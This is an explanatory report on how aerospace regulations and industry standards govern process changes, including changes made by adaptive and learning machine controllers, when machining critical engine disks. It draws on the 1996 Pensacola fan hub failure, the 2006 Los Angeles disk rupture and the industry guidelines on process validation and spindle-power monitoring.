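# Certifying AI-driven process decisions in safety-critical aerospace manufacturing

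## How a manufacturing process is approved, changed and traced

Aerospace regulators and manufacturers protect the quality of safety-critical parts mainly by controlling how factories make them. Inspection alone is not enough, because some important properties, such as how many flights a part will survive before it cracks, can be measured only by destroying the part. A company therefore begins with process validation, in which it makes and tests parts or specimens until it has shown that the process yields parts that meet the design intent. After that, it restricts changes to the process. A change that might stop the part from meeting its design intent is a substantial change and needs new validation.

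This method was developed for machines that repeat the same instructions on every part. Some newer systems adjust cutting speeds or metal printer settings while they work, and others use a model trained on data to accept or reject parts. Each adjustment is a small change to the process, made faster than any engineer could review it.

Suppose a machine is drilling bolt holes in a titanium fan disk, the heavy wheel that carries the fan blades at the front of a jet engine. Its software detects that the spindle is drawing less power than usual and raises the feed rate, the distance the drill advances with each turn, from 0.10 to 0.12 millimetres. Each hole now takes a sixth less time to drill and may have exactly the same diameter, but its wall may have a different surface condition, meaning the microstructure, finish and residual stress at or just below the machined surface. Fatigue cracks tend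 to start there, and an engine casing cannot contain the fragments of a disk that bursts at take-off speed. The disk is therefore a critical rotating part, with a published life limit at which the airline must retire it.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the engine's design and the company that builds it, but not the new feed rate as such. The feed rate belongs to a process that the company controls under those two approvals. Whether the company's engineers must agree to the change from 0.10 to 0.12, and whether the FAA has any part in it, depends on which document fixes the feed rate.

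### The chain of rules

Approval of a manufacturing process starts with the type design, the approved definition of the product. Under section 21.31 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*), the type design includes the drawings, the specifications and the "dimensions, materials, and processes necessary to define the structural strength of the product". A process is therefore part of the design wherever strength depends on it, and section 21.33 requires an applicant for a type certificate to check that manufacturing conforms to the processes in the type design. The word "necessary" leaves room for judgement. A heat treatment will nearly always qualify, but a drill's feed rate may appear on the drawing, in a specification it refers to, or in neither. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Guidelines to Minimize Manufacturing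 Induced Anomalies in Critical Rotating Parts* (2023), an industry consensus that the FAA published but did not adopt as policy, allow the instructions for making a disk to sit either in the product definition or in separate documents approved by the company's process specialists.

For large airplanes, section 25.605 also requires fabrication methods that produce consistently sound structure. A process that needs close control to achieve this, such as gluing, spot welding or heat treating, must follow an approved process specification, and a test program must support each new method. The rule for small airplanes, section 23.2250, is shorter. The eCFR's *Design and construction principles* requires the design data to define "any materials and processes used".

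Engine disks come under a different part of the code, which links design and manufacturing more tightly. The older US rule rested on a "safe life" calculation, and when the FAA asked an advisory committee to review it, the agency noted that the standards did not explicitly account for flaws that manufacture or use might introduce. The FAA replaced it with section 33.70 in a 2007 final rule, *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts*, which also aimed to bring engineering, manufacturing and service staff closer together. The engine maker must now write three connected plans. The engineering plan contains the steps that take each part out of service "before hazardous engine effects can occur" (FAA, 2022). The manufacturing plan must identify the "specific manufacturing constraints necessary to consistently produce" parts with the attributes that the engineering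 plan requires (LegalFix, *Section 33.70*). The service management plan covers maintenance and repair.

Anyone who wants to raise a drilling feed rate listed among those constraints has to persuade the people who calculated the disk's life. The FAA's *AC 33.70-1* (2022), an advisory circular on how to comply with the rule, defines a "fixed process", which manufacturers usually call a frozen process, as a manufacturing method that, once established, nobody may change without "engineering approval and alteration of the engineering plan".

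The second approval concerns the company. Section 21.137 requires a production approval holder, the company that the FAA has authorised to manufacture the product, to describe in writing a quality system that ensures every part conforms to its approved design and is safe to operate. Of the system's fifteen elements, the one on manufacturing processes is a single sentence requiring procedures to control them so that each part conforms. It does not list parameters, specify a validation method or refer to software. The company supplies those details in its quality manual, which the FAA approves under section 21.138.

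Another of the fifteen elements covers quality escapes, which are nonconforming parts that the company has already released. The company must have procedures to identify them, analyse them and correct the cause. Escapes include parts that fail to meet the requirements of the quality system as well as parts that fail to meet the design data, so a released disk that had been drilled at an unapproved feed would be an escape even if every hole were sound. If the type certificate holder determines that a defect in a released part could lead to an engine failure or another listed event, section 21.3 requires it to tell the FAA within 24 hours.

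Section 21.150 covers changes to the quality system. The FAA may review each one, and the holder must "immediately notify the FAA, in writing" of any change that may affect inspection, conformity or airworthiness. The section does not require the holder to wait for a reply. A sensible reading would not require notice of every feed-rate adjustment, but it would probably require notice of a decision to let software set feeds on critical rotating parts, since it is hard to argue that such a decision could not affect conformity.

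The European Union's Part 21 also places manufacturing processes within the type design. CS 25.605 matches the American rule of the same number, and CS-E 515, which replaced the European rule JAR-E 515, requires the same three plans for engine critical parts. One difference relevant to adaptive machines is that a European production organisation needs its authority's approval before it makes a significant change to its production management system, whereas an American one gives notice.

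None of these US or European provisions sets up a certificate for factory software. Airborne software is part of the type design and goes through its own assurance process, but the regulator usually oversees the program in a drilling machine only through the company's procedures. The FAA can inspect those procedures and witness tests, both at the main plant and at suppliers, and its findings concern the company's control of its process. The closest thing to a direct rule is section 21.137, which requires calibration of all equipment that the company uses to determine conformity. If the company also uses the spindle-power signal to accept the hole, this requirement covers the sensor that produces the signal.

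### What the industry adds

Engine and aircraft makers buy many of their parts from suppliers and pass their requirements down by contract. Most of those contracts call for AS9100, a quality management standard called EN 9100 in Europe. SAE International's *AS9100D Quality Management Systems* (2016) incorporates the general standard ISO 9001:2015 and adds requirements for aviation, space and defence. Where it conflicts with the law, the law takes precedence. AS9100D requires a company to review and control changes to production and to identify the people who may approve them, and a note to that clause lists software programs among the things a change can affect. A separate clause requires the company to validate programs that automate or control production before it releases them. The standard leaves the company to decide how to validate a program whose output differs from hole to hole.

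The International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG), which writes the standard, is replacing the regional versions with a single one, IA9100, but the publication date has moved repeatedly. NASA's *Status of the Development of IA9100* (2024) put it in the last quarter of 2026, after a change in the timetable for ISO 9001. The group then split the work into two updates. According to Amtivo's *Aerospace Standard Revision* (2025), a limited update still based on ISO 9001:2015 was due first in 2025 and then in March 2026, while Quality Magazine expected a comprehensive one in 2027. By August 2026, Lube's *EN 9100 on the Verge of Change* (2026) was forecasting late 2026 or early 2027. Halldale's *AS9100 Certification Opens Global Aerospace Supply Chain* reported that the Turkish company HAVELSAN earned certification to revision D of the old standard as late as December 2026. The planned themes that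 Lube lists include information security, counterfeit parts and human factors, but not adaptive process control.

AS9102 governs first article inspection, in which the supplier checks a part from the first production run against every characteristic on the drawing. Under revision B, the supplier must repeat the inspection in full or in part after certain changes of design, manufacturing source, process, tooling or material. The same applies to changes to a numerical-control program (the file of instructions that drives the machine) that could affect fit, form or function. An engineer who edits the feed in the file from 0.10 to 0.12 therefore triggers a new inspection if the change is judged capable of affecting function. If an adaptive controller makes the same change, the drill does the same thing to the disk but the file stays as it was, so on a literal reading no new inspection is required.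 A new inspection would reveal little anyway, because it covers characteristics on the drawing, and inspectors can seldom measure the surface condition deep in a hole. The standards register that IAQG (2025) maintains also lists documents on notification of change (9116) and on non-deliverable software (9125), which is software that a company uses but does not ship to the customer, such as a drill controller.

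Some processes, such as welding and heat treatment, produce results that measurement cannot fully verify afterwards. The industry calls these special processes, and large customers rely on Nadcap to check them. Nadcap is an industry-run programme whose auditors examine one process at one supplier in technical detail. *GKN Aerospace Earns First Nadcap Accreditation for L-DED-w* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GKN Aerospace became the first company to gain accreditation for a method that builds up metal by melting wire with a laser. Nadcap also treats the conventional machining of critical rotating parts, including hole-making, as a special process, so the drill in the example may well face this kind of audit. Like the FAA's approval, a Nadcap accreditation covers a process as a particular company runs it and does not certify the software.

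Material review is the procedure for parts that depart from their requirements. Section 21.137 requires a company to identify, segregate and evaluate such parts, and specifies that "only authorized individuals may make disposition determinations". A learned system that passes a part as conforming is performing inspection, which the company may automate if it can show that the method works. Once a part counts as nonconforming, however, a person must decide what to do with it. For critical rotating parts, the Aerospace Industries Association recommends at least one reviewer from engineering and one from quality assurance. They can scrap the part, rework it to the original requirements, repair it so that it still meets the design intent, or use it as it is. The association discourages using the part as it is wherever the departure could affect fatigue.

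### From the serial number back to the melt

All these controls depend on the company being able to find out, years later, how it made a particular disk. A critical part carries a permanent serial number, and an investigator should be able to use it to follow the records back through each machining operation to the forging, and then to the melt, the batch of titanium the metal came from. A good record of each operation lists the machine, operator, date, tool, program revision, inspection results, and any nonconformance with its disposition.

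Manufacturers trace parts so that when one fails, they can find the others at risk. If a disk cracks because of a flaw in the metal, the other disks at risk are those from the same melt, even if different factories drilled them. If it cracks because coolant failed during drilling, they are the disks drilled on the same machine around the same time, even if they came from different melts. A company that kept only the material records or only the machining records would have to inspect far more disks than necessary, or would miss some.

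Section 21.137 requires the manufacturer to keep quality records for at least five years, or at least ten for critical components. A disk limited to 20,000 flights, on an aircraft that makes four flights a day, reaches that limit after nearly fourteen years. The required period can therefore end while the disk is still flying, so a careful manufacturer keeps its records for longer.

Adaptive control also leaves a gap in traceability. On a conventional machine, the program revision is enough to reconstruct the feed rate, because the machine follows the program. On an adaptive machine, the record also needs the controller version, the limits on the controller's output and the actual feed in each hole. Process monitoring senses the cut and interrupts it when a signal passes a limit. The association recommends that companies retain the monitoring output when a special cause event occurs, meaning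 something abnormal such as a broken tool or a loss of coolant. For a machine that alters its own feed, data from uneventful holes matter as well, since a flaw in the controller's behaviour might not raise an alarm. Storing these data is practical, because two signals sampled 100 times a second, over two minutes of drilling per hole and 24 holes, come to a few megabytes per disk.

### Four kinds of automation

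People use the word "adaptive" for machines that pose different approval problems. Fixed automation, the simplest case, is not adaptive. If the program sets a feed of 0.10 millimetres per turn, the drill advances at that rate in every hole until somebody edits the file, so an approval can attach to a revision number. The main threat to that approval is an operator using the machine's override dial, and the association's training advice tells operators not to override programmed speeds or feeds. Adaptive control lets software change those speeds and feeds.

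In rule-based adaptive control an engineer writes down the response in advance. A typical rule keeps the spindle power near a target:

feed = 0.10 × (target power ÷ measured power), never below 0.08 or above 0.13.

With a target of 1.2 kilowatts and a reading of 1.0, the rule gives a feed of 0.12, as in the example. As the drill wears and the reading climbs to 1.5, the feed falls to 0.08. An engineer can calculate the feed for any reading by hand. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because a slower feed is not always gentler. The association counts maximum speed with minimum feed among the adverse combinations that a manufacturer may need to test.

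A learned controller replaces the formula with a model trained on data from earlier holes. It might take in power, vibration, temperature and the number of holes the drill has cut. After training, the company holds the model fixed, so that the same readings always give the same feed. The company can number the version, test it, and go back to it if a later one performs poorly. But it can no longer read the controller's response from a formula, and it may not know what the model will do with combinations of readings that were rare in the training data. The two limits can still restrict the model's output before it reaches the drill.

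A learning controller keeps changing its behaviour while in use. If it changes on Wednesday, two disks that produce identical sensor readings on Monday and Friday may get different feed rates. No engineer released that change, and the version that passed last month's tests no longer exists unless the factory saved a copy. Change control as AS9100 describes it depends on a named person who can refuse a change before it takes effect, but when a controller changes itself, there is no natural point at which to ask that person.

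### Who approves the new feed rate

Suppose first that the drawing, or a specification it calls up, fixes the feed at 0.10. Then 0.12 is a change to the type design, and the approval holder must classify it under section 21.93 of the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on strength, reliability or other characteristics that bear on airworthiness, and major otherwise. The holder can approve a minor change by an FAA-accepted method before submitting any data. A major change needs substantiating data, a showing of compliance and FAA approval. The classification depends on fatigue evidence, so the holder needs that evidence, or a good argument from earlier tests, before calling the change minor. If the faster feed reduces the disk's fatigue capability below its published life, that life no longer holds, and the life limit is itself part of the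 type design. Software cannot take any of these steps. A controller can lawfully vary the feed only if the design data give a range instead of a single value.

Suppose instead that the design data give no feed rate, but the company has validated the whole process on a specific disk with a feed rate of 0.10. This is a frozen process. Under the association's guidelines, a group with skills in design, materials, inspection, quality and manufacturing decides by consensus whether a change to 0.12 is substantial. If it is, the process returns to validation. If not, the group can allow it. In both cases the company records the change in its manufacturing control plan, the document that sets out every step and parameter. The FAA's definition of a fixed process would also require a change to the engineering plan. A supplier that does the drilling has to ask its customer, because the production approval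 holder is responsible for the part. If the software has already moved to 0.12 without these steps, the guidelines treat the departure from the control plan as a potential nonconformance, and the disk goes to material review even if its holes measure well.

In the remaining case, the company has tested both ends of a feed range, 0.08 and 0.13, and shown that parts made anywhere within this validated window meet the design intent. A manufacturing engineer needs only to confirm that 0.12 lies inside the window, and the guidelines then allow the change with no further validation. The people who approved the window therefore approved 0.12 before drilling began. The guidelines still require every change to be recorded in the control plan, which is practical when a person changes a feed twice a year. For a controller that changes it several times per hole, the workable reading is that the plan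 records the controller and its limits while the machine logs the values. The guidelines class any move beyond a validated limit, such as to 0.14, as a special cause event, and the monitor should stop the machine.

Even with a window in place, the company needs one approval at the start. Under the guidelines, changes to process parameters, machines and equipment could be substantial, so the same group of specialists should evaluate the controller before it drills its first production disk, and the company should consider whether it must notify the FAA under section 21.150. For a written rule or a learned controller, that evaluation covers a specific version and specific limits. A learning controller will have changed by the next disk, so only its limits will still be the ones the group evaluated.

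## The Pensacola fan hub failure of 1996

On 6 July 1996 a Delta Air Lines MD-88 with 142 people on board began its take-off run at Pensacola, Florida. It had reached about 40 knots when the crew heard a loud bang and the cockpit instruments stopped working. The left engine's titanium fan disk, or fan hub, had burst. Fragments tore through the rear cabin, killing two passengers and seriously injuring two others. The captain stopped the aircraft on the runway.

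The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, traced the burst to one hole drilled during manufacturing more than seven years earlier. According to the NTSB's *Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288* (1998), Volvo Aero in Trollhättan, Sweden, machined the hub in January 1989 for the engine's maker, Pratt & Whitney. The hub broke after 13,835 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight), well short of its published life limit of 20,000. The damage got through even though Volvo had an approved process, Pratt & Whitney had a procedure for approving changes to it, and inspectors examined the finished hub in four different ways.

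### What drilling did to the metal

Twenty-four long bolts called tie rods fasten the hub to the disk behind it. Each passes through a hole about 13 millimetres wide and 74 deep. Volvo drilled each hole to 12.2 millimetres, bored it wider in two steps, and then honed the wall with an abrasive tool. Boring and honing together removed a layer 0.47 millimetres thick from the wall.

Cutting titanium produces a lot of heat, and chips that stay in the hole rub against the wall and produce more. The NTSB concluded that the drill in one hole had broken or deteriorated in some way, that chips had packed around it, and that one patch of the wall had briefly gone without coolant. The operator would have noticed a complete loss of coolant. The patch reached at least 650 °C, hot enough for the deformed metal to form new grains. Titanium at that temperature also absorbs oxygen from the air, which leaves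 it hard and brittle.

Boring and honing removed only part of this damage. Under the finished wall, metallurgists found a 0.05-millimetre layer containing new grains, up to 7 per cent oxygen, and iron that had probably come from the drill. Below this layer, the grains were flattened along the wall to a depth of 0.15 millimetres and bent to a depth of 0.25 millimetres. The altered metal measured as high as 52 on the Rockwell C hardness scale, compared with 34 to 36 for the rest of the hub and a permitted maximum of 39.

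The brittle skin along the hole could not stretch with the softer metal beneath it, and it already contained rows of tiny parallel cracks. A spinning hub is under tension around its circumference, especially at the edges of holes, so every flight pulled those cracks open. A fatigue crack usually leaves a microscopic line, or striation, each time it advances. Investigators counted about 12,887 striations on a hub that had flown 13,835 cycles, so the crack had begun to grow almost as soon as the hub entered service in 1990. It was about 38 millimetres long when the remaining metal broke. The 20,000-cycle limit was based on a hub free of defects, so it never applied to this one.

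Volvo tried to reproduce the damage in more than 300 test drillings. Its report lists eight holes drilled without coolant until the drill broke or failed. Two had altered metal, and one of those closely resembled the accident hub. The other six showed nothing relevant. Since even deliberate abuse damaged only some of the holes, a factory that cut up an occasional sample from normal production would have had little chance of finding the problem.

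### An "insignificant" change

Volvo previously drilled these holes by a method called pecking, according to the FAA's later account of the accident, *McDonnell Douglas MD-88*. The machine withdrew a standard drill every 5 millimetres, about fourteen times per hole, and high-pressure coolant washed the chips out. Volvo used pecking because a hole six times as deep as it is wide tends to clog. It then asked to use a coolant channel drill, which carries coolant through its core to the tip and cuts the whole depth in a single plunge. This change removed the step that cleared the chips and left the coolant flow to clear them.

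Pratt & Whitney approved the request on 11 February 1988. Its review group for such decisions, drawn from design, manufacturing, materials and quality, could require parts to be cut up and examined metallurgically. The group did not do so because the company classed the change as "insignificant". Under the company's rule, any change to drilling was insignificant if later steps removed at least 0.25 millimetres of metal. The manager of its materials laboratory testified that the company's history of machining titanium holes had shown this was enough to remove any effects of the drilling.

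On the accident hub, the later steps removed 0.47 millimetres, nearly twice the required amount. The NTSB estimated that the drilling damage was about 0.61 millimetres deep, though this figure seems to exclude the deepest zone, where the grains were only bent. The rule was based on holes in which chips had presumably not packed this badly, and it determined the classification before anyone had examined the new drill. A 1982 failure was also some evidence against the rule. The fan hub of another Pratt & Whitney engine had burst on a Pan American Boeing 727 at Miami, from a crack that began in a badly machined tie-rod hole.

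The FAA audited Volvo and Pratt & Whitney after the Pensacola accident. According to the FAA, the tie-rod holes had gone through twelve changes of tooling or process between 1984 and 1996, all classed as insignificant. Pratt & Whitney's own procedure, as the auditors read it, counted new tooling as a significant change. Volvo was scrapping about 11 per cent of these hubs when it made the one that failed, which the auditors thought high. Volvo was supposed to submit metal samples cut with a sharp tool and with a tool about to be resharpened, but neither company could produce evidence of the worn-tool samples. Metallurgists had evaluated the boring and honing but not the drilling. Pratt & Whitney has since treated every change to hole drilling as significant.

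The FAA did not decide whether the drill could be used. It had approved and monitored Pratt & Whitney's system, under which the company decided on suppliers' requests. The rules still broadly work this way.

Volvo stopped using the coolant channel drill shortly after making the accident hub because the drill was producing holes with the wrong dimensions.

### What the factory inspections could see

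Volvo's inspectors measured the finished hub, checked it by eye, applied a fluorescent dye that seeps into surface cracks and glows under ultraviolet light, and did a blue etch, described below. The hub passed all four inspections.

The measurements could not have caught the damage. Boring and honing set the final diameter, so a hole damaged in drilling can still finish at the right size. These steps can also remove visible signs of a drilling problem. The operator noted chatter marks in two of the hub's holes after drilling, but Volvo's records no longer mentioned them after honing. The NTSB also found that the surface finish of the damaged area met Pratt & Whitney's requirements.

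Dimensional conformity and surface condition are therefore separate properties. Inspectors can gauge the position of the wall on every part, but the sure way to examine the metal just behind it is to cut the hole open. A manufacturer can do this to a few samples, but it has to rely on having drilled the hubs it sells the same way. If the drilling differed, even briefly and in a single hole, the samples are no guide to that hole, and more careful measurement will not show the condition of the metal.

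The blue etch was the only inspection with a realistic chance of finding the altered layer. An electrochemical bath coats the titanium in dark blue oxide, and an acid then strips some of the colour, removing a different amount where the metal's structure is abnormal. The inspector compares the remaining colour with photographs of rejectable defects. Pratt & Whitney supplied six photographs, including examples of forging laps and two kinds of overheating, but none showed this kind of drilling damage.

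Volvo's etch inspector wrote on the hub's process sheet, in Swedish, that there were manufacturing marks in one hole, and gave its position. That hole later cracked. A Volvo quality manager testified that the marks matched none of the photographs, so the inspector did not count them as an etch defect and only meant to alert the visual inspector. According to the FAA, the visual inspector checked the hole with a sharp stylus and found no groove or step, and the hub went on to Pratt & Whitney. A stylus can detect a change in shape but not in the metal, and the auditors concluded that Volvo should have sent the hub for metallurgical examination. Pratt & Whitney checked arriving hubs only for shipping damage and correct part numbers.

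When the NTSB etched the broken piece after the accident, the damaged area turned dark blue. The NTSB could not determine whether the inspector had noticed the colour or just the different texture of the wall, so it is unclear whether he had found the defect and his colleagues had ignored it. Pratt & Whitney also found six other hubs in service whose records carried similar notes. Airlines removed them, and metallurgists cut them up and found no cracks or altered metal. A note of this kind was a good reason to look further, but six of the seven hubs with such notes had no defect.

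### The crack that Delta missed

The hub needed no inspection before 20,000 cycles unless a mechanic removed it from the engine. Delta's head of technical operations testified that the airline assumed such parts were free of defects on delivery and chose its inspections to find wear and damage from use. In January 1992, after debris had struck the fan blades, mechanics examined the hub with a magnifying glass, but the crack was then about 2.5 millimetres deep and probably impossible to see.

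Delta inspected the hub with fluorescent dye during an overhaul in October 1995, 1,142 cycles before the accident. The NTSB calculated that the crack was then 35 millimetres long at the surface, with 12 millimetres on the hub's rear face and the rest inside the hole. According to published data, the method reliably finds cracks as small as about 2.5 millimetres. The probability of detecting a 35-millimetre crack was over 95 per cent.

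That percentage came from tests on flat titanium plates, whereas Delta's inspector had to search a large hub with dozens of deep holes. Water may also have kept the dye out of the crack, because Delta dried its parts by dipping them in hot water and letting the heat evaporate what remained on them. Handling may have smeared the dye on the rear face. The inspector may have skipped the spot, or he may have seen a glow and taken it for a false alarm, since he could not recall ever finding a crack in a hub of this type. The NTSB could not determine which of these happened.

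### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the fracture of the hub, which resulted from Delta's failure to detect a detectable fatigue crack. The crack had started in metal that Volvo's drilling had altered, and nobody found the altered metal at the time of manufacture. The NTSB cited the lack of redundancy in inspections of hubs in service as a contributing factor. It listed Delta's inspection first, and that inspection was the last chance to prevent the accident, but the crack came from a manufacturing defect that should not have occurred.

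Two of the NTSB's recommendations concerned manufacturing. It asked the FAA to form a task force on the limits of blue etch and similar inspections, and to warn all makers of rotating titanium engine parts that their boring and honing might not remove all the damage from drilling. Pratt & Whitney had by then added four photographs to its etch standard, but the NTSB thought other rejectable conditions probably remained unidentified. It also suggested automating part of the inspection to reduce human error, though automation alone would not have supplied the photograph missing from the standard.

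The FAA considered the coolant channel drill the main danger and wanted the 779 hubs drilled with it inspected earlier than the 2,262 drilled conventionally. The NTSB objected that the Pan American hub had cracked after pecking with a standard drill. In 1997 the FAA searched the production records for notes of burned or broken drills, chatter and similar trouble, and found 253 suspect hubs. Suspect hubs were more than twice as common with the coolant channel drill, at about 15 per cent against 6, but more of them, 140 against 113, had been drilled conventionally.

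Going back to the old drill would therefore have made such events rarer but not eliminated them. Somebody also had to notice each one as it happened, and the FAA could search only for those that operators had recorded. This is why the industry guidelines that followed, now in the Aerospace Industries Association's 2022 revision, recommend process monitoring. The FAA lists section 33.70 among the rules it introduced because of shortfalls that the investigation identified. The FAA also no longer assumes that new life-limited parts are free of defects.

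### The Los Angeles disk rupture of 2006

On 2 June 2006, a turbine disk burst in the left engine, a General Electric CF6-80A, of a parked American Airlines Boeing 767 at Los Angeles while mechanics were running the engines at high power. One fragment passed through the aircraft's belly and lodged in the other engine, and another crossed two active runways. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2006), the disk had used 9,186 cycles of its 15,000-cycle life and had passed a fluorescent dye inspection in 2001.

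The crack began at a small dent in the rear corner of a turbine blade slot, and cracks in two other slots also started at dents. The failure resembled Pensacola's but had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report*, the disk's corner radii matched the drawing, its hardness and grain structure met the material requirements, and a review of General Electric's manufacturing and American's overhauls found nothing that could have made the dents. The NTSB blamed the design, which left the stress in the corner so close to the nickel alloy's limit that a small dent was enough to start a crack. It also faulted the FAA for not ordering faster inspections after earlier cracks and a rupture in the same type of disk.

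Machining controls could not have given that corner more margin, because process validation shows only that parts meet the design intent, which was inadequate here. Manufacturing did make the problem worse on other disks of the family, where workers finished the slot corners by hand. The NTSB noted that the radii varied from slot to slot and often did not match the drawing. General Electric replaced the hand-finished radius with a chamfer, a flat bevel whose shape it could control accurately. The NTSB was not sure that this was enough and asked the FAA to require a new stress analysis of the chamfered disks.

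## The guidelines for machining critical engine disks

Jet engine makers have written their own guidelines for preventing damage like that in the Pensacola hub. The Aerospace Industries Association has a team called RoMan, short for Rotor Manufacturing, with members from GE Aviation, Honeywell, MTU Aero Engines, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and Safran. FAA staff worked with the team on the 2022 revision of the guidelines, which the FAA published in January 2023. A 2022 FAA presentation also lists foreign regulators among the team's members.

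The document is industry consensus, not FAA policy, so a company that departs from it breaks no rule. Most of the detail on monitoring and adaptive machining is in the appendices, which the team offers as information, not as formal recommendations.

The guidelines cover everything that happens to a disk after forging. According to a 2017 summary by the association's rotor committee, slightly under 30 per cent of rotor cracks and other events came from manufacturing-induced anomalies in this stage. These are rare flaws, such as overheated or torn metal. Other disks fail because of flaws in the metal itself, as at Sioux City in 1989.

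The committee's data also showed a significant fall over the previous decade in cracks and events caused by manufacturing. The association credits this to better methods, such as those it recommends. That is plausible, but the figures depend partly on how the industry classifies its failures. For example, the guidelines say slot-making probably caused the damage in the 2006 Los Angeles rupture, whereas the NTSB blamed the design.

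### Scatter, drift and rare events

No two holes come out alike, so the fatigue lives of disks made by one process vary around an average. A company can allow for this scatter when it sets the published life. The allowance fails if the process drifts and the average life falls, for example because tools start to wear faster. It also fails if a drill breaks or chips pack in a single hole, even if the other holes are unaffected.

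Samples can reveal scatter and drift, but they seldom catch rare events. The association therefore relies on validation and change control to keep the normal process where it should be, and on process monitoring and inspection to deal with rare events.

Inspection is the weaker of these two defences. The association rates eddy current testing, which finds flaws by inducing small currents in the metal, as the best method for cracks but generally ineffective for overheated or distorted layers. Blue etch works better on such layers in titanium, but it has limits too. In one study of hole-making, layers that should have turned dark blue sometimes came out light grey, and iron from steel drills interfered with the coating; the damaged layer in the Pensacola hub also contained iron.

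### Validating one part or a range of settings

Validation begins when the engine designer identifies the critical rotating parts. A group of specialists then reviews each part's features, such as holes, slots and bores, and picks out those that depend on a sensitive process, one that needs close control. As an example criterion, the association suggests selecting features with sensitive processes whose predicted fatigue life is less than four times the published life or less than 100,000 cycles. For a hub with a published life of 20,000 cycles, four times is 80,000, so any such feature with a predicted life below 100,000 cycles would be selected.

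The association calls this group the process validation function. The same group judges later changes, and it should include a development engineer responsible for the machining method. If its members cannot reach a consensus, the final decision must protect the design intent. In 1988, Pratt & Whitney used a numerical rule to classify the new drill as an insignificant change, whereas under the guidelines the group approves the rules for change.

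The group can validate a process in either of two ways. In part-specific validation, the company makes a full-size disk exactly as it will make the production disks, with the same tools, fixtures and machines. Metallurgists then cut it up and examine the metal. If a feature that limits the disk's life uses a new material or technique, the company should consider testing a whole disk as well, for instance by spinning it repeatedly in a pit. Because one disk is a very small sample, it should last at least as long as the average life predicted from the company's fatigue data. If it does not, the company should test more disks.

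The company then declares the life, writes the process into its manufacturing control plan and repeats that process. The plan fixes the steps, settings, tools, tool-change intervals, cutting fluid and inspections, and includes instructions for when something goes outside its limits. The evidence covers only the settings used on the test disk, so the specialists have to evaluate every later change, however small.

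Generic validation shows that a range of settings is acceptable. Suppose a company wants to drill one titanium alloy at feeds between 0.08 and 0.13 millimetres per turn and spindle speeds between 300 and 500 turns per minute. It drills specimens at the extremes of both settings with new and worn drills. Metallurgists examine the grain structure just below the surface and measure the roughness and the residual stress, which is the stress left in the metal after cutting. The company also runs fatigue tests on specimens, including some cut with resharpened drills if it uses them, and compares the results with the data it uses to calculate disk lives.

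The worst results may come from the corners of the range. At maximum speed and minimum feed, the drill tends to rub instead of cut, which heats the wall. At minimum speed and maximum feed, each turn cuts a thick chip and loads the cutting edge heavily. Two settings give four corners, and testing each with a new and a worn drill gives eight conditions. The association lets companies choose which extremes to test, singly or in combination, so they need not run all eight. Once the range passes the chosen tests, it becomes a validated window.

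Testing the corners works if damage gets steadily worse towards the edges of the window. Heat mostly behaves this way, because it rises with cutting speed, but vibration may not. A milling cutter vibrates when the changing forces on its teeth excite a natural frequency of the tool, the machine or the part. This can happen at one speed in the middle of the range and not at the speeds on either side. A company that validates a window for milling would therefore also need to test some settings inside it.

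Companies often combine the two routes on one disk. Holes suit generic validation because a small specimen can reproduce a hole. A general area such as a bore, the large opening at the disk's centre, is harder to reproduce, so a company may validate its turning operations on the specific part. Turning, the most common way of machining these parts, means cutting the disk as it rotates on a lathe.

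### Testing a substantial change

The association says a substantial change may involve the order of the steps, the process settings, the machine, the fixtures, the tools, the material of the part or the tool, or the supplier. Every change goes to the group unless it falls inside a validated window.

To test a change, the company first needs to know that the existing method produces a sound feature. It then makes the same feature by the old and new methods, cuts both up and compares the metal. If the new method leaves the surface in identical or better condition, the company can accept it as equivalent. It may first have to measure residual stress, which a polished section under a microscope does not show.

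If there are substantial differences, the company then runs fatigue tests, either on specimens that reproduce the surfaces left by the old and new methods or on whole parts. A new method that lowers fatigue capability is acceptable if the feature still meets the part's published life, but the company must record the lower capability and use it in every later life calculation.

This comparison tests only normal cutting. If Pratt & Whitney had cut open holes made by the old and new drills in 1988, it might well have found sound metal in both, because the damage that led to the Delta accident appeared only when something else went wrong.

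The comparison is much better at catching a gradual change, but only if someone runs it. The association describes a company that rough-ground the blade slots of nickel disks and then finished them by broaching, which means pulling a long toothed cutter through the slot. The company had measured how deeply the grinding heat affected the metal and left enough material for the broach to remove the whole affected layer. Over time it switched to harder and harder grinding wheels, which lasted longer, without checking what they did to the metal. The heat-damaged layer grew deeper until the broach left some of it in the slots. The association calls this inadequate change control of a validated process. A rule based on the thickness of metal that later steps remove, like the one Pratt & Whitney used, is safe only while the depth of damage stays the same.

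### Setting the limits of a power monitor

Process monitoring is meant to stop the cut before a rare event harms the disk. The association prefers a machine that stops automatically to one that only lights a warning lamp, because an operator may be running several machines at once. For drilling, it recommends measuring the power drawn by the spindle, together with one or more of cutting fluid flow, cutting fluid pressure, spindle speed and feed. The power monitor normally subtracts the power the machine uses when it spins without cutting, so the signal reflects only the cut.

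To set the limits, the company takes at least three drills at random from its normal supplier. If it uses resharpened drills, one of them should be resharpened. It runs each drill about 25 per cent beyond its tool change point, so a drill that production would replace after 24 holes makes 30, and records the power in every hole.

The three drills should behave alike. In one of the association's examples, one drill drew much more power than the others because its poor geometry made it rub. The company should document the cause, replace that drill and continue until it has three consistent runs.

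The highest reading up to the tool change point then becomes the baseline. For example, if the highest reading from any of the three drills in holes 1 to 24 is 700 millivolts, that is the baseline. Holes 25 to 30 may well give higher readings, but the company leaves them out because a baseline taken from overworn drills would set the alarm limits too high. In the association's example, the yellow limit is 100 millivolts above the baseline and the red limit is 300 above it, so the limits here would be 800 and 1,000 millivolts. These margins are illustrative, and each manufacturer should either correlate its monitor's signal with actual surface damage or set conservative limits from its own data.

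At the yellow limit, the machine can finish the hole, because the company has set the limit low enough that doing so is harmless. The operator then stops the operation, changes the drill, tells the supervisor and documents the event. At the red limit, the machine pulls the drill out immediately, and the operator marks the hole, tells the supervisor and documents the event. Some manufacturers then rescue the hole by drilling it slightly larger, with the monitor running, if the design can tolerate a larger hole. Otherwise the disk goes to material review.

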